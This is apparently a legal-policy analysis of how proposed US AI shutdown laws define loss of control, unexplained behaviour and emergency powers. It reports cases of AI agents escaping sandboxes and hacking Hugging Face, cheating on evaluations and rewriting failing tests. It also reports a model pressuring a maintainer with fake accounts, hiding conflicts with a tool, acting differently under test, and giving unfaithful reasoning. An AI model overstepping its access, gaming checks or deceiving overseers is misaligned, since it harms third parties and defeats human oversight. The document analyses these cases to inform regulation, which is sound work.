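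The clause also sets no minimum level of seriousness. Fortune (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure the model's abilities. If an agent on a customer's project rewrites a failing software test so that it passes, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The company would have to report this and every similar case within 15 days. The bill requires the Secretary's order to be proportionate, which limits the response but does not narrow the trigger.

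A 2026 Senate text on GovInfo lists, among other risks, AI that could "substantially reduce the ability" of developers, operators or authorities to oversee it. The text does not mention the AI's goals. Investigators can look for evidence of reduced oversight in access records and disabled monitors. In the Hugging Face case, they would start from the undisputed fact that agents used internet access that OpenAI had withheld.

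A test based on conduct would miss a trading agent that stayed within all its permissions while gradually working towards cornering a market. A trigger that used the word "goal" would cover that agent, if anyone could prove the goal. I would still be reluctant to base an emergency power on an AI system's goals, because the evidence is likely to be weakest when officials have the least time.

### When developer, operator and user disagree

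The "or" in "developer or operator" is as ambiguous here as it is in the bill's harm clause. Suppose an insurer, as operator, instructs an AI agent to talk customers out of appealing against refused claims, which the developer's terms of use forbid. If an incident occurs whenever either party did not intend the agent's goal, the agent may cause one by complying, because the developer did not intend that goal, or by refusing, because that goes against the operator's instructions.

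When the operator's instructions conflict with the developer's limits, a drafter can give the limits priority, for instance by counting as loss of control only conduct outside "the operator's instructions, within the limits that the developer has set". Refusing an instruction that the developer forbids would then never count as loss of control, but obeying it would. Treating obedience this way is reasonable if the developer's limits exist for safety, but less so if they only protect its business.

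The definition does not mention users. Someone who tricks a public chatbot into writing scam emails has given it a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, this is a loss-of-control scenario, even though the fraudster controls the chatbot. Such fraud may well justify suspending the account, but calling it loss of control would make the term cover nearly all misuse.

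### Software errors and high stakes

Most software errors do not change a system's goal. A purchasing agent that misreads "1,000" and orders 10,000 boxes of gloves still has the goal of restocking the hospital. But an ordinary mistake can also give a system an unintended goal. In 2019, OpenAI researchers described a coding error that reversed the reward signal while a language model was training overnight. The model learned to write text that was as sexually explicit as possible. The researchers found the bug in the morning and fixed it. Few people would call this a loss of control, even though the model had pursued the opposite of the intended goal.

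Excluding ordinary software does not solve the problem. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, excludes "conventional software that operates solely through predetermined rules". This exempts a payroll program but not a language model with faulty conventional code around it, because that system does not operate "solely" by such rules. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such exception, and its definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously.

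A test of whether people could still correct the system would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "control". A clause could apply only if the unauthorised conduct "continues after the developer or operator has tried to stop it, or goes undetected for more than 24 hours". It would no longer apply to the glove order once somebody cancelled it, but it would apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, which ran for days before OpenAI noticed.

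After its general definition, the bill lists four examples of loss of control:

- disobeying instructions in a context "relating to critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context"
- changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights

The words "including with respect to" introduce the list, and it is unclear whether a listed example is enough by itself or must also involve an unintended goal. An agent at a waterworks, for instance, might be told to keep a valve shut but open it because a faulty sensor shows dangerous pressure. The agent has disobeyed an instruction in critical infrastructure, but its goal, a safe pressure, is what the operator wanted. This is a covered incident only if the example is enough by itself.

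The bill does not define "high-stakes context". The Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, defines "critical infrastructure" as assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. A court would probably use that definition to interpret the vaguer phrase, so that it covered a military hospital but perhaps not a mortgage application, even one with high stakes for the family. The words "relating to" make even the defined term imprecise, because an assistant that writes an electricity company's newsletter works in a context relating to critical infrastructure. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses would be a better model, or the clause could depend on whether the system can change the physical operation of the infrastructure.

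### When a text also requires injury or added risk

Other US texts use "loss of control" without defining it and limit it in different ways. New York's RAISE Act appears twice in the table because its wording changed.

| Text | Conduct outside anyone's control | Deceiving the developer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pursuing an unintended goal; no injury needed | Concealment from monitoring; no added risk needed | Report, and Homeland Security may order a halt |
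| FRONTIER Act | "Loss of control"; no injury needed | Must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Report |
| SB 53 | "Loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury | Same as the FRONTIER Act | Report |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user"; must be evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Not listed separately | Report |
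| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Report |

In a hypothetical case, an agent at a chemicals distributor switches off its own activity log and copies customer records to an outside server. Staff stop it within an hour and nobody is hurt. If the model is large enough for these texts to apply, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary order a halt, and the FRONTIER Act would require a report if this amounted to loss of control. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the developer would not have to report the event as loss of control. But if a warehouse worker sprained a wrist because of what the agent did, the developer would have to report it, because the text sets no minimum severity for "bodily injury", even though the sprain is weak evidence of how dangerous the agent is.

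The injury requirement is defensible because, when the term is undefined, nothing else keeps trivial errors out. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that loss of control still has no agreed method of evaluation, and that the federal framework it reviewed in June would leave one to be worked out later with the companies under evaluation. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement but adds no definition, so developers may report everything or almost nothing. That is tolerable for a report, but an order to halt the agent would need a definition.

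Requiring added risk is a compromise, but it leaves the baseline unclear. After the incident at the distributor, one engineer might argue that the model is no more dangerous than it was last week, since it could always have done this. Another might reply that the company's estimate of the danger has risen. The deception clauses in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to conduct that "demonstrates" materially increased risk. This wording favours the second engineer, because an event can demonstrate a risk that already existed. OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident as a "warning shot" would help to show increased risk. Someone would also have to show that the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and getting around a control is not always deception.

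New York's bill originally had the widest wording about conduct. It covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Without the risk requirement, the wording would cover much normal activity. An agent that runs a nightly backup on its operator's instructions acts without a user's request, and so does a chatbot that refuses to answer. The risk requirement was almost all that distinguished the backup from an emergency. The wording could also miss a serious case, because a model that hacks a company to finish a user's task is arguably acting at that user's request.

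Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to align it with California's law, and the amendments replaced this definition. In June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum grouped the two states' laws together as requiring actual harm, unlike that month's federal draft. The early wording needed repair, but the change removed New York's only trigger for autonomous conduct that involved neither injury nor deception.

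### The exclusion for testing

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sound because without it, a company whose testers did their job well and got a model to resist shutdown would have to report the incident and might be ordered to switch the model off. That would give the company a reason to run gentler tests, and much of what is known about these behaviours comes from such testing. In the release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter cites controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

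The exclusion becomes a problem when the behaviour affects systems outside the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

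That conclusion is probably right, though the government could argue against it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an agent on another company's servers has left any environment that OpenAI controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments, and a benchmark of 898 set tasks is certainly structured. The government would have to persuade a court that the break-in was not part of the test, even though it happened during the test and for the sake of it.

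The exclusion may not cover the earlier escapes, which happened during training, because training a model is not obviously testing it. An agent that got onto the internet in May might therefore fall outside the exclusion, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July fell within it. Both episodes mainly involved unreleased models, which the bill may not cover. The government would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sold access to it and Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data. Even then, the government would have to deal with the exclusion and the argument about goals.

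The drafters wrote the exclusion before the break-in became public, but the sponsors kept it when they introduced the bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, they present the bill as a response to cases where a "deployed" model goes rogue, which does not describe the research model.

SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which applies only to its deception clause and exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A model that deceived its developer during a hacking test would not be exempt, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. The phrase "this behavior" leaves unclear how closely the test must match what the model did. If a legislature used the same words for hacking, OpenAI could argue that its test was designed to elicit hacking, while Hugging Face could reply that the test was not designed to elicit the hacking of Hugging Face.

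A boundary would be easier to apply: "The exclusion ends when the system acts on any computer, account or person outside the written test plan." Investigators could check this by comparing the plan with the logs. The clause should also require that the owner of every system in the plan has agreed to take part, so that a company cannot simply list "the internet". Testers could still provoke any behaviour inside the boundary.

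Congress could also keep the exclusion for shutdown orders but drop it for reports, so that officials would learn of an escape without gaining power over every experiment. The Senate text on GovInfo goes further and expressly includes risks that arise during training, testing and evaluation. That would be too broad for a shutdown trigger, because a successful red-team exercise reveals the kind of potential danger the text describes. After the incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A containment duty could apply before a test began, when there was nothing yet to shut down.

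### Unauthorised decisions in everyday systems

Most organisations that adopt a rule against "unauthorised decisions" will apply it to lending, benefits or purchasing, where a decision can be wrong without being unauthorised. A loan officer who is allowed to lend $20,000 and lends it to someone who never repays has made a bad decision, but had the authority to make it. The same can happen with an AI system, so the clause has to refer to the authority the system was given and leave the quality of its decisions to another rule.

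Organisations often give an AI system authority by setting a limit. A credit union might let an agent approve loans of up to $20,000, and the agent might then approve two $15,000 loans to the same borrower in one afternoon. Each loan is within the limit, but the total is not. Adding "per borrower in any 30 days" would make clear that the limit applies to the total. The limit also covers only approvals, so it is unclear whether the agent may refuse a loan. In Europe, the law may not allow it to. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A court could therefore find that a bank's system was making decisions even though the bank believed it only gave advice.

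An AI system's authority to act can also depend on human approval. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might have to approve every suspension that an AI system proposes, and might approve 400 in an hour, or one every nine seconds. All 400 suspensions would have the required approval, but the caseworker probably would not have considered them. The office could require the caseworker to open each file and record a reason before the approval takes effect, and could check afterwards that this was done. If it required "meaningful" approval instead, people would disagree about what counts as meaningful.

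The operator may lack the authority it is trying to pass on to the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. It worked as the government had designed it, but in 2019 the government conceded in court that income averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A trigger that applies only when a system departs from its operator's instructions would not cover a case like this. The clause should therefore refer to instructions "that the operator had legal power to give".

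A purchasing agent's authority usually comes from its role. It might be told to keep the office supplied, and for months it buys paper and coffee. Then the printer breaks and it buys a new one for $900. The instruction does not mention printers. If every purchase the instruction doesn't mention is unauthorised, the agent will break the rule constantly, but if all such purchases are allowed, almost nothing it buys will be unauthorised. A third option is to make the agent ask when its instructions don't mention a purchase, and to treat the purchase as unauthorised only if the agent goes ahead without an answer.

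Human employees fill such gaps with common sense. A clerk told to clear a backlog of applications knows that this does not mean approving them all. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* cautions that mapping the actions of AI systems onto human ones can hide significant differences between them. An instruction detailed enough for the clerk may therefore not be detailed enough for an agent, and a company that reuses its staff manual to set the agent's limits will leave many of them unstated.

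Passwords also don't settle what counts as authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not "exceed authorized access" under the federal hacking law, because the sergeant was entitled to use that part of the database, though not for that purpose. If a company leaves "unauthorised" undefined, the term could be read the same way, so that an agent with a company credit card may buy anything the card will pay for.

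A workable clause would say that "an action is unauthorised if the system exceeds a written limit, uses an account or tool that the operator did not assign to the task, or proceeds without an approval that its instructions require." Under this wording, the airline chatbot that promised a forty-dollar refund against policy acted without authorisation if the policy was one of its written limits. Halting the chatbot would not cancel the promise. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The clause should also state how many such promises the airline will tolerate before it switches the chatbot off.

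## Triggers based on unexplained or emergent behaviour

An AI system sometimes puzzles its operators without breaking any limit or hurting anyone. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. Drafters have good reason to cover such cases, because odd behaviour can be the first sign of a serious fault. But if they treat "unexpected", "unexplained" and "emergent" as synonyms, the clause may cover almost everything or almost nothing.

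### Four meanings

Unexpected behaviour departs from a prediction. Unexplained behaviour has a cause that nobody has found yet, while unexplainable behaviour has a cause that nobody can find with any available method. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed into the system.

| Example | Unexpected | Unexplained | Unexplainable | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's manual describes its chatbot as English-only. The supplier deliberately adds Spanish and forgets to tell the bank. | Yes | No | No | No |
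| A rule-based fraud filter holds back a payment, as it does with about one in 500. The log would show which rule applied, but nobody has looked. | No | Yes | No | No |
| A neural network for playing Go picks one of two equally good moves. No available method can trace the whole reason. | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A developer trains a model only to predict text, but it can also translate French because the training text included bilingual pages. The manual lists this ability. | No | No | No | Yes |

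The Go move is unexplained as well as unexplainable, because if nobody can find a cause, nobody has found it.

The four words also differ in how easy they are to apply. Bank staff can check the manual to find out whether the Spanish replies are unexpected. The held payment stops being unexplained as soon as a clerk reads the log. Whether the Go move is unexplainable depends on the state of research, so the answer could change without anyone amending the clause. An official can't decide whether an ability is emergent without knowing what the developer intended.

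The US Department of Defense's principle on deactivating AI systems uses another word, "unintended". The *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, from the department's advisers on the Defense Innovation Board, had proposed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but the department left out "escalatory or other". "Escalatory" would have given officers some idea of what the board was worried about, although "or other" meant that the phrase still covered any unintended behavior.

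### Why a literal trigger covers nearly everything

If "unexplained" behaviour means behaviour with no full causal account, even ordinary outputs meet the condition, and the operator must shut the system down as soon as people start using it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to cook on a cold evening and it suggests leek soup. An engineer can give a rough reason, such as that the model learned from many recipes and people like soup in winter. But nobody can trace the billions of calculations behind the answer and identify the ones that led to leeks rather than onions. Anthropic introduces its research on large language models with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

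Researchers are still far from being able to fully explain an AI system's behaviour. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a neural network the way people read a computer program, and are pursuing it on a model with a single layer. One difficulty is that some connections between a model's parts look important but do nothing useful.

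If any explanation counts, a clause that requires shutdown for unexplained behaviour will almost never apply. A developer could truthfully say "The model learned this from its training data" about nearly everything a language model does, whether harmless or harmful.

Doctors have long used drugs whose effects were known but not fully explained. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it works until 1971. Doctors prescribed it in the meantime because they knew what it did and at what dose. Similarly, an operator may be able to run an AI system safely if staff have measured what it does, even if nobody can fully explain it. A shutdown trigger can then focus on behaviour that differs from what they measured.

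### What researchers can explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations cause its behaviour. Researchers in this field explained the Russian answers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. A description scored higher the more closely the rebuilt numbers matched the originals.

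The researchers applied the method to five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and when they looked, they found such examples.

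This is far from a full account of the model, but it is enough for a shutdown clause. The researchers confirmed the cause without relying on the tool that led them to it, and the developer could remove that cause.

The failures are just as relevant to a drafter. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motive, which lay behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor that used the new descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. It still failed at least 85% of the time, even though there was certainly a motive to find. The descriptions also sometimes contain invented details, and producing them is too expensive for continuous monitoring.

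Finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", and edited the plan so that the couplet would rhyme with "mouse" instead. The edit worked only about half the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the same problem among the limits of interpretability, and adds that researchers may find one cause of a behaviour and miss others. It describes these limits as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

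Researchers can explain the least about the behaviour of the systems most likely to need an emergency stop. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds a substantial gap between explaining GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in frontier models. Most successes in interpretability involve narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), whereas an agent's inputs change with every step.

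Two leading interpretability teams no longer treat a complete understanding of models as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced a move at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully and now gives more attention to tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A clause that requires the cause of a particular fault to be found is therefore closer to these teams' work than one that requires a complete explanation, though they will not always find the cause.

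### The model's own account

An operator who relies on a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, to explain its behaviour may be misled. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question and models frequently followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some models also continue writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found it inventing plausible steps towards an answer it already had.

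Written reasoning tends to be more accurate when the model cannot solve the problem without it, which makes it useful for some hard tasks. But newer models may depend on it less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

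Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. An investigator who read only the reply would have thought the tool worked. Evidence from the model's internals suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that.

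A shutdown clause should therefore require engineers to check a model's explanation of its behaviour before accepting it. If an agent deletes a customer's files and writes that it needed the disk space, engineers can repeat the task with plenty of space and see whether it deletes them again.

### The dispute over "emergent"

In research on language models, "emergent" took on a narrower meaning in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to chance up to some model size, then rises well above chance. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

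Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump might come from the way researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, summarises the argument, which is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and a marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

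| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily, but its score seems to jump when only fully correct answers get credit. The jump disappears if the scoring gives credit for each correct token.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another source of sudden jumps by sorting test questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse before they got better, while results on easy questions improved, declined and then improved again. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The average rose sharply once results on the easy questions began to improve for the second time. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict where the jump would come, which weakens the claim that such jumps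 are unpredictable.

Researchers also disagree about what "emergent" means. Du and colleagues proposed comparing models by how well they predict text rather than by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if a developer built only large models, nobody could tell whether smaller ones would have lacked an ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that other studies call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it.

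None of these meanings works well in a shutdown clause. Under the 2022 definition, an official could not tell whether a system's abilities were emergent by observing that system alone, because the test compares it with other models. A developer could also make the jump in performance disappear by choosing a different metric. The looser meaning covers much of what people use chatbots for, as well as harmless internal features such as the "emergent mental workspace" that Anthropic found in Claude.

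Dangerous abilities are still a concern even if Schaeffer's argument is right. If a cyberattack needs all ten of its steps to succeed, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. An increase in that score from 11% to 60% is alarming even if each step improved gradually. A drafter can address this by naming the ability and the score in the condition. For example, shutdown could be required if a model completes more than 20% of the tasks in a named hacking test when the developer's written forecast was below 5%. Officials could apply that condition without deciding whether the ability was emergent.

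### The Facebook negotiation bots

In June 2017 Facebook researchers published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on training chatbots to bargain. When two of the bots practised against each other, they drifted from English into repetitive phrases that people could not follow. An early report, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017), mentioned in a calm tone that the researchers had needed to adjust the model.

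By the end of July the story had changed. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected some of the headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language".

The researchers knew why the bots had developed a private language, and they had not panicked. They had rewarded the bots for good deals but not for using English. *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* (The Week) quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the team: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." His colleague Mike Lewis said they had wanted bots that could talk to people, according to The Independent. A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK that the private language was affecting the study and that the bots were experimental (*Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*). *How The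 Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (Sneha, 2017) reports Batra's clarification that the team had reprogrammed the bots to use English rather than shutting them down.

A clause that required a halt for "emergent behaviour" would have applied to the bots' private language, even though the language could be explained and posed no danger. The bots were only dividing up imaginary objects.

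The bots had also learned to feign interest in an item so that they could later "concede" it. They did this in language people could read, and it caused much less alarm than the garbled English, but a company using such a bot with customers would have more reason to worry about the bluffing. Similarly, when OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another in 2026, the danger came from what they did to Hugging Face rather than from how strange the messages looked.

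### How drug trials and nuclear plants define surprise

The company that sponsors a US drug trial describes the drug's known effects in an investigator brochure. *IND safety reporting*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an event as "unexpected" if the brochure does not list it, or does not list it at the specificity or severity observed.

If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. A particular kind of stroke is unexpected if the brochure mentions only strokes in general, because it is more specific. An effect that is well known in similar drugs also counts as unexpected unless the brochure mentions it for this one. Two doctors with the same brochure should therefore usually agree on whether an effect is unexpected, even if one of them predicted it.

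The sponsor must report an unexpected event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it is also serious, such as a death or hospital stay, and there is evidence that the drug caused it. The deadline is 15 days, or 7 if the event was fatal or life-threatening. The sponsor does not have to explain how the drug caused the event. The sponsor must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction that the brochure already lists.

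Too many reports can hide the important ones. The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Investigators, Sponsors, and IRBs* warns that when an event is common among the patients even without the drug, such as heart attacks in older people, individual reports are "almost never informative". Interpreting them requires comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Deaths among a chatbot's many users likewise need to be compared with deaths among similar people who do not use it.

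Nuclear regulators use the plant's safety analysis as their reference document. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the same code, requires operators to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours if a plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". An older version of the rule also required a report whenever a plant was outside its design basis, meaning the conditions its designers had planned for. NRC staff recommended dropping that requirement because some of the reports had little to do with safety. They kept the wording about unanalysed conditions, which covers only those that significantly degrade safety.

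The wording was still not clear enough, and the NRC later issued a supplement to its guidance on degraded and unanalysed conditions. A newer rule for commercial reactors is more exact because it refers to a condition "not analyzed under § 53.450" of the Code of Federal Regulations, so an inspector knows which analysis to check.

Once an operator has notified the NRC of an event, the nuclear rules require it to immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This rule does not require the operator to shut the reactor down. Each plant's technical specifications set the conditions for shutdown, using measurable limits and often a time for repair. If one of two emergency cooling systems fails, for instance, the operator typically has 72 hours to restore it before it must start shutting the reactor down.

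### A test based on a document

The same approach could work for AI. A clause would name a reference document that describes the system's normal behaviour, define how large a departure from that behaviour counts, require a minimum severity, and set a deadline for explaining the departure.

Suppose a health service runs an English-language advice line with an AI assistant. The supplier states in its documentation that the assistant answers in the wrong language in at most one in 10,000 conversations. The line handles 20,000 conversations a week, so staff should expect at most about two such errors a week on average. At that maximum rate, four or more errors would occur by chance in about one week in seven, so four is a poor threshold. Eight or more would occur in only about one week in 900, so the service could treat eight or more in a week as a departure from the documented behaviour.

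The severity condition is met because a caller with chest pain might not understand an instruction to call an ambulance. The same fault in a tool that suggests names for pets would be a nuisance and should not trigger the clause. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows how often a severity condition would be needed. It lists cases with minimal real-world impact, such as Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages, which few operators would consider a reason to halt a whole system.

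The clause also has to state what counts as an explanation. A workable standard is that engineers identify a cause they can change and show that changing it returns the behaviour to the documented range. The faulty translations behind the Russian answers are this kind of cause. A description of the model's tendencies is a weaker explanation. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several break-ins by the company's models partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This may be true, but it does not yet identify anything an engineer could change and test.

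The causes of some unexplained behaviour will take months to find. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute published its analysis on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations had expertise and access to the records, and their analyses still took about three months.

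A drafter should therefore base the deadline on how long the operator can safely run the system without knowing the cause, not on how long research takes. For the advice line, that might be 72 hours. An agent that attacks strangers can't safely run for any length of time, so the operator should halt it first and explain its behaviour afterwards.

The clause also needs to specify when the deadline starts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic found an incident from January that an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. If a 72-hour deadline had started with the event, it would have passed seven months before anyone knew about the incident. Starting the deadline at discovery avoids this, provided that the clause also requires the company to search its logs at fixed intervals.

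Sometimes nobody will find the cause. The health service might instead add a simple check that stops any reply in the wrong language before it reaches the caller. If tests show that the check works, the service has dealt with the danger, and the clause could allow this in place of an explanation.

### Dangers that nobody thought to document

The test can cover dangers that nobody imagined, because its document describes known behaviour and anything left out counts as a departure. If the advice line's assistant began writing to callers' employers, that would be unexpected because no one had thought to include it in the document. One such letter could be severe enough to meet the condition, without any calculation of rates.

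A developer could try to defeat the test by describing everything vaguely. A warning in the manual that the system "may occasionally take actions the user did not request" would cover the letters to employers and almost anything else. Anthropic notes that it had described motivated reasoning and harmful persistence in earlier documents about its models. If a general description were enough, the fake accounts might not count as unexpected. Under the drug rule, a brochure that lists a mild or general effect does not cover a more severe or specific one, and an AI clause should copy that part of the rule.

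A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test is harder to deal with, because developers base much of their documentation on tests. Anthropic looked for signs of such suspicion in Claude's activations and found them in 16% of tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, though Claude never voiced the suspicion. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. These measurements are uncertain because the method can produce false descriptions, but they are still a good reason to base the reference document partly on records of ordinary use, and to correct it when it doesn't match those records.

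Even a good document will not cover every danger. Suppose the assistant slowly begins to favour one manufacturer's medicines. Each answer is reasonable, and nobody has thought to count brand names, so every measurement stays within the documented range. A pharmacist who reads a random sample of conversations every month might or might not notice the pattern. A clause about "unexplained behaviour" would do no better, because people can apply it only to behaviour they have noticed.

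## Evidence, urgency and review in the proposed emergency powers

An official deciding in an emergency whether a shutdown condition has been met will usually have incomplete evidence. The US proposals differ on how sure the official must be, how soon the company can respond, and when a judge can review the decision.

Suppose outside testers discover that a frontier model will guide a user through making a dangerous pathogen, including steps that aren't publicly available. The developer promises a filter within days, but the testers doubt it will work.

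### From suspicion to order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text from July 2026, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it extends to a research model that no customer has used.

An independent verification organisation, a licensed firm that the largest developers would have to retain to assess their safety measures, may alert the Secretary to the danger. The firm must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and that the developer's precautions do not reduce that risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Three days is a long time in an emergency, though the bill also calls for referral as soon as practicable. The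 Secretary may act without a referral and is not required to act on one.

The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a "preliminary determination" without a technical assessment. The bill does not specify how much evidence this determination requires. The developer must normally get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to present its case, but the bill sets no minimum notice period, so it could be as short as an hour.

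The Secretary can skip the notice period if the risk is too imminent to allow it, and must then give the reasons in writing. Every order under section 8 concerns an imminent risk, so a Secretary will nearly always have an argument for skipping it. A narrower exception would apply only if serious harm could happen during the notice period, or if the developer was likely to use the time to hide evidence.

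A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of receiving the application. The order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first. A developer that applies on the day the order arrives can therefore expect it to end by day 37, unless a final order replaces it.

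Before the hearing ends, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this "the burden of justifying the order", which sounds more demanding than the bill's text. The bill does not define adequate evidence. In federal contracting, where an agency can suspend a company from bidding if there is adequate evidence of misconduct, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. A federal appeals court has compared this standard to the probable cause police need for an arrest. It is a low standard for taking a company's main product off the market, but defensible for an order that lasts 45 days. The review process is harder to defend, because the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, decides whether the order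 was justified.

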